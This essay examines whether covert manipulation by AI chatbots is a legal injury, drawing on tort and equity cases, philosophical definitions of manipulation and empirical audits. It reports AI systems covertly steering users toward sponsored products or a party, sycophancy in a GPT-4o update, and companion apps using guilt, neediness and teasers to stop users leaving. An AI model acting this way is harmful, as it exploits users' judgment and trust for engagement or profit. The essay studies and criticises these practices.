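# Manipulation by AI systems as a legal injury

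## Injury, loss and covert influence

Manipulation by an AI system is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it, though the exact test is in dispute. If a chatbot changes someone's mind by means they cannot see, and they suffer no quantifiable loss, has anyone wronged them in a way a court can act on? The defendant would be a company, since a chatbot has no legal personality and no money. It might be the developer that trained the underlying model, or the operator that built a product on the model and offers it to the public.

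When a chatbot talks a pensioner out of her savings, a court can see the loss in her bank statement, but covert influence may leave no such evidence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish the economic harm of online manipulation from what they regard as the deeper harm, which is to a person's autonomy, or power to make their own decisions. A lawyer has to find a legal category for the harm to autonomy, and the categories depend on a distinction that ordinary English blurs.

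### Injury and damage

In law, an injury is the invasion of a legally protected interest, whether or not a measurable loss follows. Damage is a loss or setback of a kind for which courts award money, and that money is called "damages". Injury and damage usually occur together, as when a careless driver breaks a cyclist's arm, but either can occur without the other. A baker who opens next door to another baker and takes half the trade causes a heavy loss but no injury, because nobody has a legal right to keep customers from a competitor. A stranger who walks across a field without permission and leaves it unharmed injures the owner without causing damage.

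Lawyers call a wrong "actionable per se" when the victim can sue without proving any loss. Battery is the standard example. In *Hawkins v. Hawkins* (1991), the North Carolina Court of Appeals listed its elements as intent, harmful or offensive contact, causation and lack of privilege (a legal excuse such as self-defence), and did not include actual damage. An unwanted kiss is enough, even if it leaves no mark and causes no financial loss, because the rule protects people's control over their bodies as well as their physical health.

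False imprisonment works the same way, and the UK Supreme Court applied the principle broadly in *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011). The British government had held two foreign nationals after their prison sentences, pending deportation. Its published policy presumed in favour of release, but between 2006 and 2008 officials applied an unpublished policy that was a near-blanket ban on release, which made the detention unlawful. Officials would have lawfully detained both men anyway if they had followed the proper rules, so the secret policy caused them no loss. A majority still held the government liable. The fact that the men would have been detained anyway affected only the size of the award, which was £1. Three of the nine justices would have awarded more, to mark the importance of the right, and three others would have found no liability.

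The case suggests that, if courts put covert influence in this class, the company could not escape liability by showing that the user would have reached the same opinion without its influence. But the user might receive only nominal damages of one pound.

American law has a similar rule. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), campus officials had stopped a student from speaking about his religion, and the college then dropped the policies behind the order. His remaining claim was for nominal damages, a token sum for a violated right. The US Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, with one justice dissenting. It reasoned that the common law (the law that judges build up case by case) had always allowed such awards, and so had avoided the odd result of ranking small economic rights above important rights that are hard to value in money. This reasoning will appeal to anyone who thinks a manipulated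 vote matters more than a $20 overcharge, but it only helps people who already have a legal right. The student had a First Amendment right against public officials, and the Court said explicitly that a claimant must still plead a recognised cause of action. Whether anyone has a legal right not to be manipulated by a private company is the question at issue.

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant broke it, and that damage resulted. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing that kind of harm to that person. Without damage the claim fails, however careless the defendant was. The American torts text *Existence of an Injury* adds that the damage must generally be physical, to a person's body or tangible property.

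English cases on what counts as bodily damage are useful for thinking about minds. The UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018) reviews the main ones. In *Cartledge* (1963), steel dressers had inhaled dust that scarred their lungs without their feeling or knowing it. The House of Lords held that they had suffered damage because the scarring had reduced what their lungs could do. In *Rothwell* (2007), asbestos had left workers with pleural plaques, patches of thickened membrane around the lungs that almost never cause symptoms or lead to disease. Lord Hope was willing to call the plaques an injury, but the workers still lost. Damage, in Lord Hoffmann's formulation, means being "worse off, physically or economically", and a bodily change can leave a person no worse off or even better off, as a successful operation does.

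*Dryden* fell between the two. Workers in a factory that made catalytic converters had become sensitised to platinum salts. They had no symptoms and would develop none if they stayed away from the salts, but staying away meant losing their jobs. The workers won because the change in their bodies had reduced their capacity to work.

Under *Cartledge*, a person can suffer damage without noticing it, so the fact that an influence was hidden does not in itself bar a claim. *Rothwell* makes it harder to show that covert influence caused damage at all. A changed belief is a change in a person, but it is much less clear that it leaves the person worse off in a sense that a court would accept, and feeling bad about it afterwards is not enough. Discussing the *Rothwell* litigation in *Risk and Anxiety*, Fordham (2008) observes that courts have never regarded unhappiness, distress or anxiety about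 a risk as sufficient damage for negligence.

### Tort, contract and equity

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. Examples include battery, false imprisonment and negligence. The textbook *Introduction to Tort Law* lists reputation and privacy among the interests that tort law protects, so the injury need not be physical. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether tort law could also protect a person's judgment.

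Damages for breach of contract aim to put the injured party where they would have been if the promise had been kept. A chatbot's user normally has a contract with the company, formed by accepting its terms at sign-up. Slanted advice would breach that contract only if the company had promised something that rules it out, such as impartial advice.

Equity is a body of rules that the English Court of Chancery developed to give relief where the ordinary courts' rules worked unfairly. In England and most American states, the same judges now apply both sets of rules. Two equitable doctrines, undue influence and unconscionable dealing, look at how someone came to agree, which is close to what a victim of manipulation complains about. Undue influence is a ground for undoing a transaction that one party obtained by abusing influence over the other. Unconscionable dealing covers bargains that one side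 won by taking unfair advantage of the other's weakness.

Equity also offers a different remedy. Compensation pays the claimant for being worse off, while rescission undoes the deal, so that each side gives back what it received. Suppose a carer bullies an old man into selling her a painting for £10,000, which is exactly what it is worth. He is no poorer, so compensation for his financial loss would be zero. Rescission would return the painting to him and the money to her. Equity can therefore protect a person's choice even when they have lost no money. But rescission needs a transaction to undo, and much of what a chatbot might change in a person's life involves no transaction.

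### How a language model comes to steer its users

The simplest way for a chatbot's operator to influence users covertly is to place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, which the user does not see and the model generally follows. The operator can also retrain the model on examples that lean one way, and may use either method on behalf of a paying sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 frontier models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told five models to steer shoppers towards sponsored e-books; the models did so, and most of the shoppers did not notice. OpenAI began testing advertisements inside ChatGPT at the start of 2026, according to KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026),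 and Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees them on its free and low-cost tiers. An advertisement next to an answer differs from a slanted answer, but it does give the company a reason to care what the user buys.

Training can also produce steering that nobody asked for. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, the chatbot drifts towards agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens. Training on reactions from live users can have the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing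 it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards users' well-being, also describes a commercial pressure, since companies measure whether users stay and come back but seldom measure how those users are doing months later.

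### Three test cases

Three invented cases put these differences to work.

THE PURCHASE: a lonely user of a companion app announces that he will leave; the app, as designed, answers with appeals tuned to his fear of abandonment, and over six months he spends $4,000 on extras. (A companion app is a chatbot product offered as a friend, partner or confidant.)

THE BELIEF: an assistant secretly tuned by its operator to favour one party changes a user's vote; she loses no money.

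An AI system trained for engagement might draw a user into 300 extra hours of chat and away from friends, even though no one intended it. The user is not diagnosed with any illness.

| Case | What the user lost | What the company intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| THE PURCHASE | $4,000, in exchange for extras | To hold on to departing users by appeals of this kind |
| THE BELIEF | No money; she cast her vote differently | To move users towards one party without their knowing |
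| THE HABIT | 300 hours and time with friends; no money, no diagnosed illness | High engagement, but not this effect on the user |

All three cases are plausible. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) cites press coverage of a married man who had spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for his virtual girlfriend by the time his wife found out. *Position* describes a case much more severe than THE HABIT, in which a late-night chat turned into days of continuous engagement. The user's sleep and eating got worse as the assistant kept up a sense of progress and urgency. THE BELIEF closely resembles one of four scenarios that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tested against UK law with the law firm AWO. In it, a companion chatbot gradually reinforces an ideological stance until its user's politics have moved towards intolerance. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective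 Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports that the law offers no clear recourse for influence on opinion or for emotional harm.

It is hard to say how much the user in THE PURCHASE lost. He paid $4,000 and received extras worth $4,000 at the app's own prices. If he enjoyed them, a defence lawyer will say that he got what he paid for, and his real complaint is about how he came to pay. Intention is also hard to establish. Someone at the company chose to use appeals to fear when users tried to leave, but quite possibly nobody there knew that this man existed, let alone that he was lonely.

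In THE BELIEF, the intention is entirely clear, but there is no loss. Battery requires intent but not loss. However, it also requires contact, and nobody touched the user. She may by now sincerely agree with the party she voted for, in which case she won't think of herself as a victim.

Negligence requires no intent, so it is the natural claim to consider in THE HABIT, but the user has no damage that the law recognises. Three hundred hours is a lot of time, but he spent it more or less willingly, talking to something he could have closed. A diagnosis of depression would help him, because courts accept psychiatric illness as damage, but he might still lose. One of the workers in *Rothwell* became clinically depressed on learning of his plaques, and he also lost, because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would fall ill at the news.

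## Tests for telling manipulation from persuasion

A user who sues over manipulation needs a rule that separates it from persuasion, which is lawful however well it works. Most of the candidate rules began as philosophers' definitions of the everyday concept, written without liability in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, sorts these definitions into rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of force. No definition has won general agreement, largely because people apply the word to tactics as different as flattery, nagging, guilt trips and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgment), and a definition that fits some of these tends to miss the others.

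A rule can also be too broad and condemn conduct that everyone accepts. Two more invented cases can be used to check for this. In THE APPEAL, a charity sends a letter that includes a photograph of a hungry child and asks for £20. The letter is true, and anyone can see who sent it and why. In THE PITCH, a car salesman lists five real advantages of a car and does not mention that a rival model has a longer warranty. A rule that made the charity or the salesman liable would also cover most fundraising, advertising and political campaigning, so a court would have good reason to reject it.

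### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily have discovered it by trying to work out what was affecting them. A judge applying this definition would look for an intention to influence, a covert method, and a weakness that the method exploited. The weakness could be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or a personal one, such as a fear of being abandoned.

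Neither the charity nor the salesman is manipulating anyone, since the donor and the car buyer know what is going on. THE BELIEF is close to a textbook case of manipulation, because the operator meant to influence votes and hid the tuning. The operator's best argument is that trusting an assistant is not a weakness.

THE PURCHASE is a harder case. The user could see that the app was pleading with him not to go, but not that the company had designed it to plead at the moment of leaving and to fit the plea to his particular fear. Susser and colleagues would probably consider this influence hidden, because their test is whether the target is conscious of the strategy behind it. THE HABIT does not meet the first element, because nobody intended the effect.

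The standard objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several examples from other philosophers. In one, a father who does not want his adult daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a worker openly sets out to tempt a rival for promotion, a recovering alcoholic, back to drink. Both cases look like manipulation, though neither influence is hidden.

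When a target notices the manipulation, Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. People who know about an influence can allow for it as they would for any other fact, so strictly speaking the manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. Klenk objects that this makes the test depend on the target's awareness rather than the manipulator's conduct. If a car buyer saw through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the appeal would no longer count as manipulation, although the salesman had acted just as he would with a buyer who was fooled. Whether someone had been manipulated would depend partly on how alert or lucky they were, and a victim who could have seen through the trick might seem to be at fault.

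The dispute would matter in court because the company would search the user's chat history for any sign of suspicion, and a man who had once typed "you're only saying that to make me stay" might lose his case. A court could avoid most of this by asking what an ordinary user could readily have discovered. But that test does not help with another of Klenk's examples, in which Zaire, an online marketer about to turn 30, knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products and still begins to doubt her choice not to have children. If the advertisers are manipulating her, manipulation does not require secrecy.

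### The disclosure test

A judge could instead ask whether the influence would still have worked if the company had explained to the user exactly what it was doing. The nearest source for this test is the philosopher Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He calls it sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The test is practical because a judge can apply it without a theory of what a weakness is, and a company can try it before launch by showing the explanation to half its users and comparing the results.

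In THE BELIEF, a notice saying that the operator had tuned the assistant to favour one party would probably ruin the effect. But the charity could print under its photograph that pictures of children raise more money, and people would still give.

The result in THE PITCH depends on how much the salesman has to explain. He loses nothing by saying that he is paid to sell cars and will stick to the good points, because buyers already assume that. But if he must also mention the rival's warranty, he may lose the sale, and the test becomes a general duty to volunteer unfavourable facts. To avoid this, a court would have to limit the explanation to how he is trying to influence the buyer.

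The bigger problem is that some influences work even on people who understand them. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, such as which option comes first, without removing any option. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) points out that a nudge can keep working after people learn of it. A 2021 paper on manipulative web design, cited in *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, takes its title from a user's complaint, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it." The lonely man in THE PURCHASE may know that the company built the app to keep him and stay anyway, and the same goes for THE HABIT. A disclosure test would therefore give the best defence to the company with the most compulsive product.

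The test also wrongly counts harmless influence as manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, observes that people often use non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities and make conversation easier. A host who puts a shy guest at ease in this way would spoil the effect by explaining it. Cohen accepts that this is manipulation because he does not think manipulation is typically bad. A court that awards damages for manipulation could not accept such a broad definition.

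### Respect for reflective choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a test that does not depend on secrecy. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Trickery and covert influence are common ways of failing to respect it. Sunstein's earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2023) made the test a matter of degree, calling an action manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. Under the newer wording, a judge would examine how the company treated the user rather than measure how much thinking the user did.

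All three test cases plausibly count as manipulation under the definition. The app in THE PURCHASE plays on fear just as the user tries to act on a decision he has already made. The operator in THE BELIEF withholds the fact the voter most needs to weigh the advice. THE HABIT closely resembles a puzzle case in Sunstein's *Manipulation*, in which a platform's AI learns which videos each user will click on, and some teenagers seem to become addicted. The definition does not expressly require intention, though it would be odd to call something trickery if nobody intended it.

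The controls are the difficult cases. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein lists stirring emotions and hiding crucial information among the things a manipulator might do. The charity stirs emotions, and a strict judge might say that the salesman hides crucial information.

Any test based on bypassing reflection has similar difficulty with harmless nudges. If all influence of this kind is manipulation, nearly everyone is a manipulator. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. The two statements mean the same thing, so reasoning does not explain the difference. Similarly, dressing well for an interview tells an employer almost nothing about how the candidate looks on a normal day, but it still helps the candidate.

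One can narrow the test to influence that skips reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, but then even a guilt trip falls outside it. If one instead widens the idea of reasoning to include suitable emotions, the judge has to decide which emotional appeals are suitable, which is the question the test was supposed to settle.

Presenting a choice can be manipulative even though it has to be presented in some way. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that, because some presentation is unavoidable, choosing the more effective one cannot be manipulation. An AI company could say the same, since every answer has to put something first. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Passengers in a crowded subway carriage cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the closing door to make him late for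 his interview. Likewise, an assistant has to mention one political party first, but that does not excuse an operator who secretly makes sure it is always the same one.

Sunstein responds to the nudge problem by separating what manipulation is from whether it is wrong. For example, a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk could be justified. The approach is coherent, but a court that adopted it would need a second rule to decide which manipulation to excuse.

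### The influencer's own standards

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision. The standards are those of the person doing the influencing. A judge applying this test would ask whether the company tried to make the user believe, want or feel something that the company itself regarded as false or unwarranted.

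Lying has the same structure, since a liar asserts what he does not believe. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) credits the definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and rationality. That would help a judge, who could decide the case without a theory of free choice.

A charity that appeals to pity for a hungry child is not manipulating donors, because it thinks pity is the right response. Nor is a salesman manipulating a customer if he thinks his car is the better buy. But if he knows she ought to care about the warranty and talks about the sunroof to distract her from it, he is manipulating her. That conclusion seems about right, though a court might be reluctant to hear the case.

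Under this test, THE PURCHASE is manipulation because the company designed the app to make its user feel that he is abandoning someone when he closes it, though the company presumably does not believe that he is. THE HABIT does not count, because nobody was trying to produce a faulty state of mind.

A test that depends on the operator's own beliefs may fail to catch a sincere operator. Suppose an operator secretly tunes its AI system to favour a party it thinks is right about everything, and hides the tuning only because it thinks voters are stubborn. It can say that it is leading the user towards what it believes is the truth, and so is not manipulating her. A judge could ask whether the operator would accept the same treatment from its opponents, but a real zealot might say yes. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the belief or reason must actually be faulty. In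 a case about a vote, a court applying that standard would have to decide whether supporting a particular party was a mistake, which no court should do.

Pressure is another difficulty for this account. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is not trying to make the parent believe or feel anything inappropriate, but nagging is a standard example of manipulation. To cover such cases, Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, extends the account to mistakes in general, so that pressure counts as manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their better judgment, as when the parent gives in to get some peace. Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works this way. The Journal of Practical Ethics planned a special issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen answer each other, with responses from four other philosophers in March 2027.

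Noggle's extension fits the user in THE HABIT well. If he meant to see his friends but kept chatting, he made the kind of mistake Noggle has in mind. But under the 1996 definition, he was manipulated only if someone tried to cause that mistake.

### Indifference to reasons

Under Klenk's test, someone manipulates you if they aim to get you to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and do not care whether that method shows you any reasons you may have for doing it. They need not want you to go wrong. Klenk first called this "careless influence" but later switched to "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" made people think of someone lazy, whereas a good manipulator may plan with great care. The indifference concerns only whether the method reveals reasons.

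This fits the way companies develop software. A company may test ten versions of a farewell message and keep the one that gets the most users to stay. If it would have kept that message regardless of its content, THE PURCHASE is manipulation. The test's great advantage is that it also covers THE HABIT, because the company aimed for longer chats and trained the system on whatever produced them. Klenk makes the same argument about the algorithms that choose what appears in social media feeds.

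Whether an operator is indifferent depends on how it tunes the assistant. An operator that keeps whatever wording moves the most votes is indifferent. An operator that tells the assistant to give the party's best honest arguments is not obviously indifferent, although it hides the instruction.

The drawback of this test is its breadth. Many charities presumably compare two versions of a letter and keep the one that raises more money. Many car salesmen mention true advantages only because doing so sells cars, and would switch to another method if it sold more. On a strict reading, all of them are manipulators. Klenk accepts this kind of result because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with young children. As with Sunstein, the court would then need another way to identify the wrongful cases.

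### Systems that nobody told to manipulate

Several of these tests require an intention, and it is unclear where to find one in a chatbot. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as purchases or time on the platform. It could easily settle on tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One can insist that manipulation requires a mind, or drop the requirement of intention altogether. There are also positions in between. A chapter by Pepp and colleagues in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* suggests speaking as if machines manipulated people, even if they do not literally do so. The encyclopedia mentions asking whether the designer took enough care to keep the system from manipulating people, which a lawyer would recognise as close to negligence.

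In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take a computer science approach. They set out four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how one might measure each, rather than proposing a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Suppose a recommender system shows a user a post at each step t, when the user is in a state of mind s(t), and receives a reward r(t) if the user engages with the post. If training maximises only the immediate reward r(t), it does not reward the system for changing the user. If training maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, the system has an incentive to change the user, because a post that changes s(t+1) can make later rewards more likely. Long horizons matter because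 changes such as addiction take many steps to develop. Engineers can test for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user's state.

A system can have an incentive without acting on it, so Carroll and colleagues treat intent separately. For them, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the effect serves its objective. This definition does not require the system to be conscious, and they insist that designers remain responsible. Engineers could test for intent by changing how simulated users respond to the system and checking whether it changes its tactics to keep its influence over them. If it does, the influence is unlikely to be accidental. An expert witness could present this kind of evidence about how the system tends to behave, although no agreed method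 yet exists, and judges might resist the word "intent".

Covertness is hard to measure. Many AI systems are covert in the trivial sense that hardly anyone, including their designers, understands how they work. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

Harm is even harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires knowing how the person would have developed without the system. Comparing them with how they were at the start does not work, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news service keeps them informed.

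A judge who required all four elements would clear the charity and the salesman, since neither does anything covert. But the voter in THE BELIEF would probably lose, because it is hard to show that she is worse off for having voted differently. She could reply that losing control over her own decision is itself a harm. That may be right, but then almost all manipulation is harmful by definition, and the harm requirement excludes almost nothing. The incentive requirement does not suit her case either, because the operator may have put a hidden instruction in front of her conversation without any special training. The four elements fit THE HABIT much better, because Carroll and colleagues were writing about systems that manipulate without anyone having meant them to.

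Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, does not require intention, because many parties shape an AI system, including those who supply data, train the model and run the service, and the system may manipulate users without any of them having wanted it to. She defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence by an AI system on what a user thinks, believes or decides, without the user's full awareness. She lists six elements: the user's beliefs or behaviour change; the change comes mainly from interaction with an AI system; the user lacks full awareness or informed consent; the mechanisms are subtle, such as playing on emotions or biases; the effect may build up gradually; and the system can affect many people at once.

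All three test cases easily satisfy this definition. The charity and the salesman would too if they used a chatbot, because no user is *fully* aware of why a conversation changed their mind. So would a patient AI tutor that gradually convinced a nervous pupil that she was good at mathematics. The last two elements do not narrow the definition, since they describe features of most popular chatbots.

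Cheong, however, thinks that eliminating AI manipulation is unrealistic, and she proposes review boards and professional ethics rules for developers rather than a rule for damages. A broad definition does much less harm when it leads only to closer review by a committee.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) starts from the same difficulty but argues that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse the problem, because the standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that one often cannot find behind an algorithmic feed. This keeps the concept of manipulation clear, but the user in THE HABIT would need another name for his complaint.

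### What a legal rule needs

To work in court, a definition of manipulation must capture the concept, require only facts that a claimant can prove, let designers know in advance what it forbids, and exclude ordinary advertising and advocacy. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, set similar requirements when they tried to define the "subliminal techniques" that the EU's draft AI Act would have banned. They wanted a definition that covered the worrying cases and gave designers guidance without obliging companies to run extensive checks on every system that affects a user's decisions.

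| Test | Test cases that count as manipulation | Controls that count | Proof | Notice to designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | THE PURCHASE, THE BELIEF | Neither | Fair | Good |
| Disclosure | THE BELIEF; the others are doubtful | Neither, if only the method needs explaining | Good for groups, poor for one user | Good |
| Respect for reflective choice | All three | Perhaps both | Poor | Poor |
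| Influencer's own standards | THE PURCHASE; THE BELIEF, unless the operator is sincere | THE PITCH, if the salesman is insincere | Fair | Good |
| Indifference to reasons | All three, though THE BELIEF depends on the tuning | Both, if only results matter to the sender | Good | Fair |
| All four dimensions | THE PURCHASE and THE HABIT, if the user can prove harm | Neither | Poor | Fair |
| No intention needed | All three | Both, if a chatbot does the talking | Fair | Poor |

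These grades are rough. Indifference does well on proof because a company's own records will show if it chose a farewell message by measuring only how many people stayed. Noggle's test also depends on internal evidence, but that evidence is rarer because employees seldom write down that they are trying to give customers unwarranted feelings. The disclosure test is well suited to experiments, but an experiment on thousands of people can only show how users react on average, so it can't establish whether a particular voter would have changed her mind had she known.

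The main weakness of Sunstein's test is vagueness. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) favours some form of legal right against manipulation but warns that it runs a serious risk of both vagueness and overbreadth. A rule is vague if people can't tell what it forbids, and overbroad if it forbids things it should allow. A clear rule can still be overbroad, but the two faults often go together, because a company that can't tell what a rule forbids may avoid harmless things to be safe.

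Cohen's view strengthens the objection. He thinks manipulation is a cluster of features, such as getting into someone's head, exploiting their vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, and that no particular set of them is necessary or sufficient. If he is right, legislators and judges will find no sharp line between manipulation and persuasion.

The vagueness objection is weaker than it looks, because courts apply "reasonable care" every day and nobody can define that sharply either. But drivers and surgeons can learn roughly what reasonable care means from generations of decided cases, and the designer of a companion app has nothing comparable to consult. The first companies to face a general rule against manipulation would find out what it meant at their own expense. Overbreadth is the more serious objection, since even a long line of precedents would not help a charity if they were unfavorable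 to it.

Some combinations of tests work better than any single test. The most promising combination requires both indifference to reasons and a method that ordinary users could not readily discover. The claimant would not have to prove that anyone wanted to mislead him, and the charity and the salesman would not count as manipulators because they use their methods openly. THE PURCHASE would count as manipulation, and so would THE BELIEF if the operator tuned the assistant for results. THE HABIT would probably count too, because even though everyone knows in general terms that apps compete for attention, the user did not know which tactics this system had learned to use on him.

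This combination has two problems. It excludes open pressure, so a company could defend itself by announcing its guilt trips in advance, and Zaire would have no complaint about the baby advertisements. It also covers a great deal of personalised advertising, because advertising software typically selects whatever works without giving an explanation. Some of that coverage is welcome. Susser and colleagues describe a psychiatrist whose advertisements go to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst, and few people would defend that targeting. But a shoe shop whose software sorts the page by what sells would also risk liability. Requiring the claimant to show that the method exploited a vulnerability would protect the shoe shop and still cover THE PURCHASE, but the other two users would be left arguing about whether trust or boredom is a vulnerability.

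A more cautious court could combine Noggle's test with the disclosure test. The company would be liable only if it tried to produce a state of mind it regarded as unwarranted and the influence would have failed had the company explained it. Honest advertisers would face little risk of liability. But the combined test would also exclude sincere partisans, companies whose products create habits by accident, and companion apps whose lonely users would have stayed even after an explanation.

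Where nobody intended the effect, one could add a requirement of harm to Cheong's definition. This would exclude most everyday influence, including the maths tutor's. But the wrong would no longer be actionable per se, because the claimant would have to prove damage. The claim in THE BELIEF would fail, and the user in THE HABIT would have to show that 300 hours of chat had left him worse off in a way the law recognises.

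The alternative is to do without a general test. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Anne Barnhill suggests asking what bothers people about a given influence, and whether that kind of influence is objectionable, instead of arguing over whether it counts as manipulation. Sunstein, more practically, would begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices, especially those that resemble theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money and time. Violations of such rules are easy to prove, and designers can tell in advance what is forbidden, but the rules are also easy to evade. A rule against playing on fear of abandonment when a user tries to leave would cover THE PURCHASE, but the company could comply by switching to flattery.

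## What experiments show, and what one user could prove

Some companion apps already plead with users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps and ended every one by saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for six tactics, such as protesting that it was too soon to go, hinting at something the user would miss, or claiming that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to a public purpose), and none of its replies used any of the tactics.

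In the audit, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the apps' replies were real. This makes the audit good evidence of what the apps do when someone says goodbye, but weaker evidence of how often people meet these tactics. Many users close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations with real people, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, though long conversations included one more often.

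De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot gave either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. After the plain "Goodbye and take care", they sent 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 more seconds on average. When the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, those averages were 3.60 messages and 98 seconds. The reply most like the one in THE PURCHASE, in which the bot said it needed the user and existed solely for them, led to averages of 0.93 messages and 42 seconds. All five manipulative replies kept participants chatting longer than the plain goodbye did.

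Participants' ratings suggest that the teaser kept people chatting by making them curious, and that the other replies did so partly by making them angry, so that they wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not seem to need an established attachment.

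Another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated it. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but objected to some more than others. On a 100-point scale of whether the company deserved to be sued, the neutral reply scored 16.6, the teaser 17.2, and a reply in which the bot grabbed the user's arm 37.4. The teaser, the most effective tactic, did not significantly increase people's wish to quit the app or warn others either. A jury might react the same way. But these people were reading someone else's conversation, and they may have noticed tactics they would have missed in their own.

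The experiment's 98 seconds fall far short of showing a $4,000 loss. The experimenters told participants to say goodbye, so the participants had not decided to leave, and nobody asked them for money. Still, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of companion apps, describes platforms making money from this kind of engagement, for example by limiting how much a user can chat.

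### Argument, information and technique

A good argument changes minds too, so evidence that chatbots change minds does not by itself show that they manipulate people. This matters most for the political experiments. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), earlier studies had found that conversations with AI moved people's political attitudes by 10 percentage points or more. The paper's own experiments also measured behaviour and found sizeable effects on it. That helps the user in THE BELIEF, who complains about a vote as well as an opinion.

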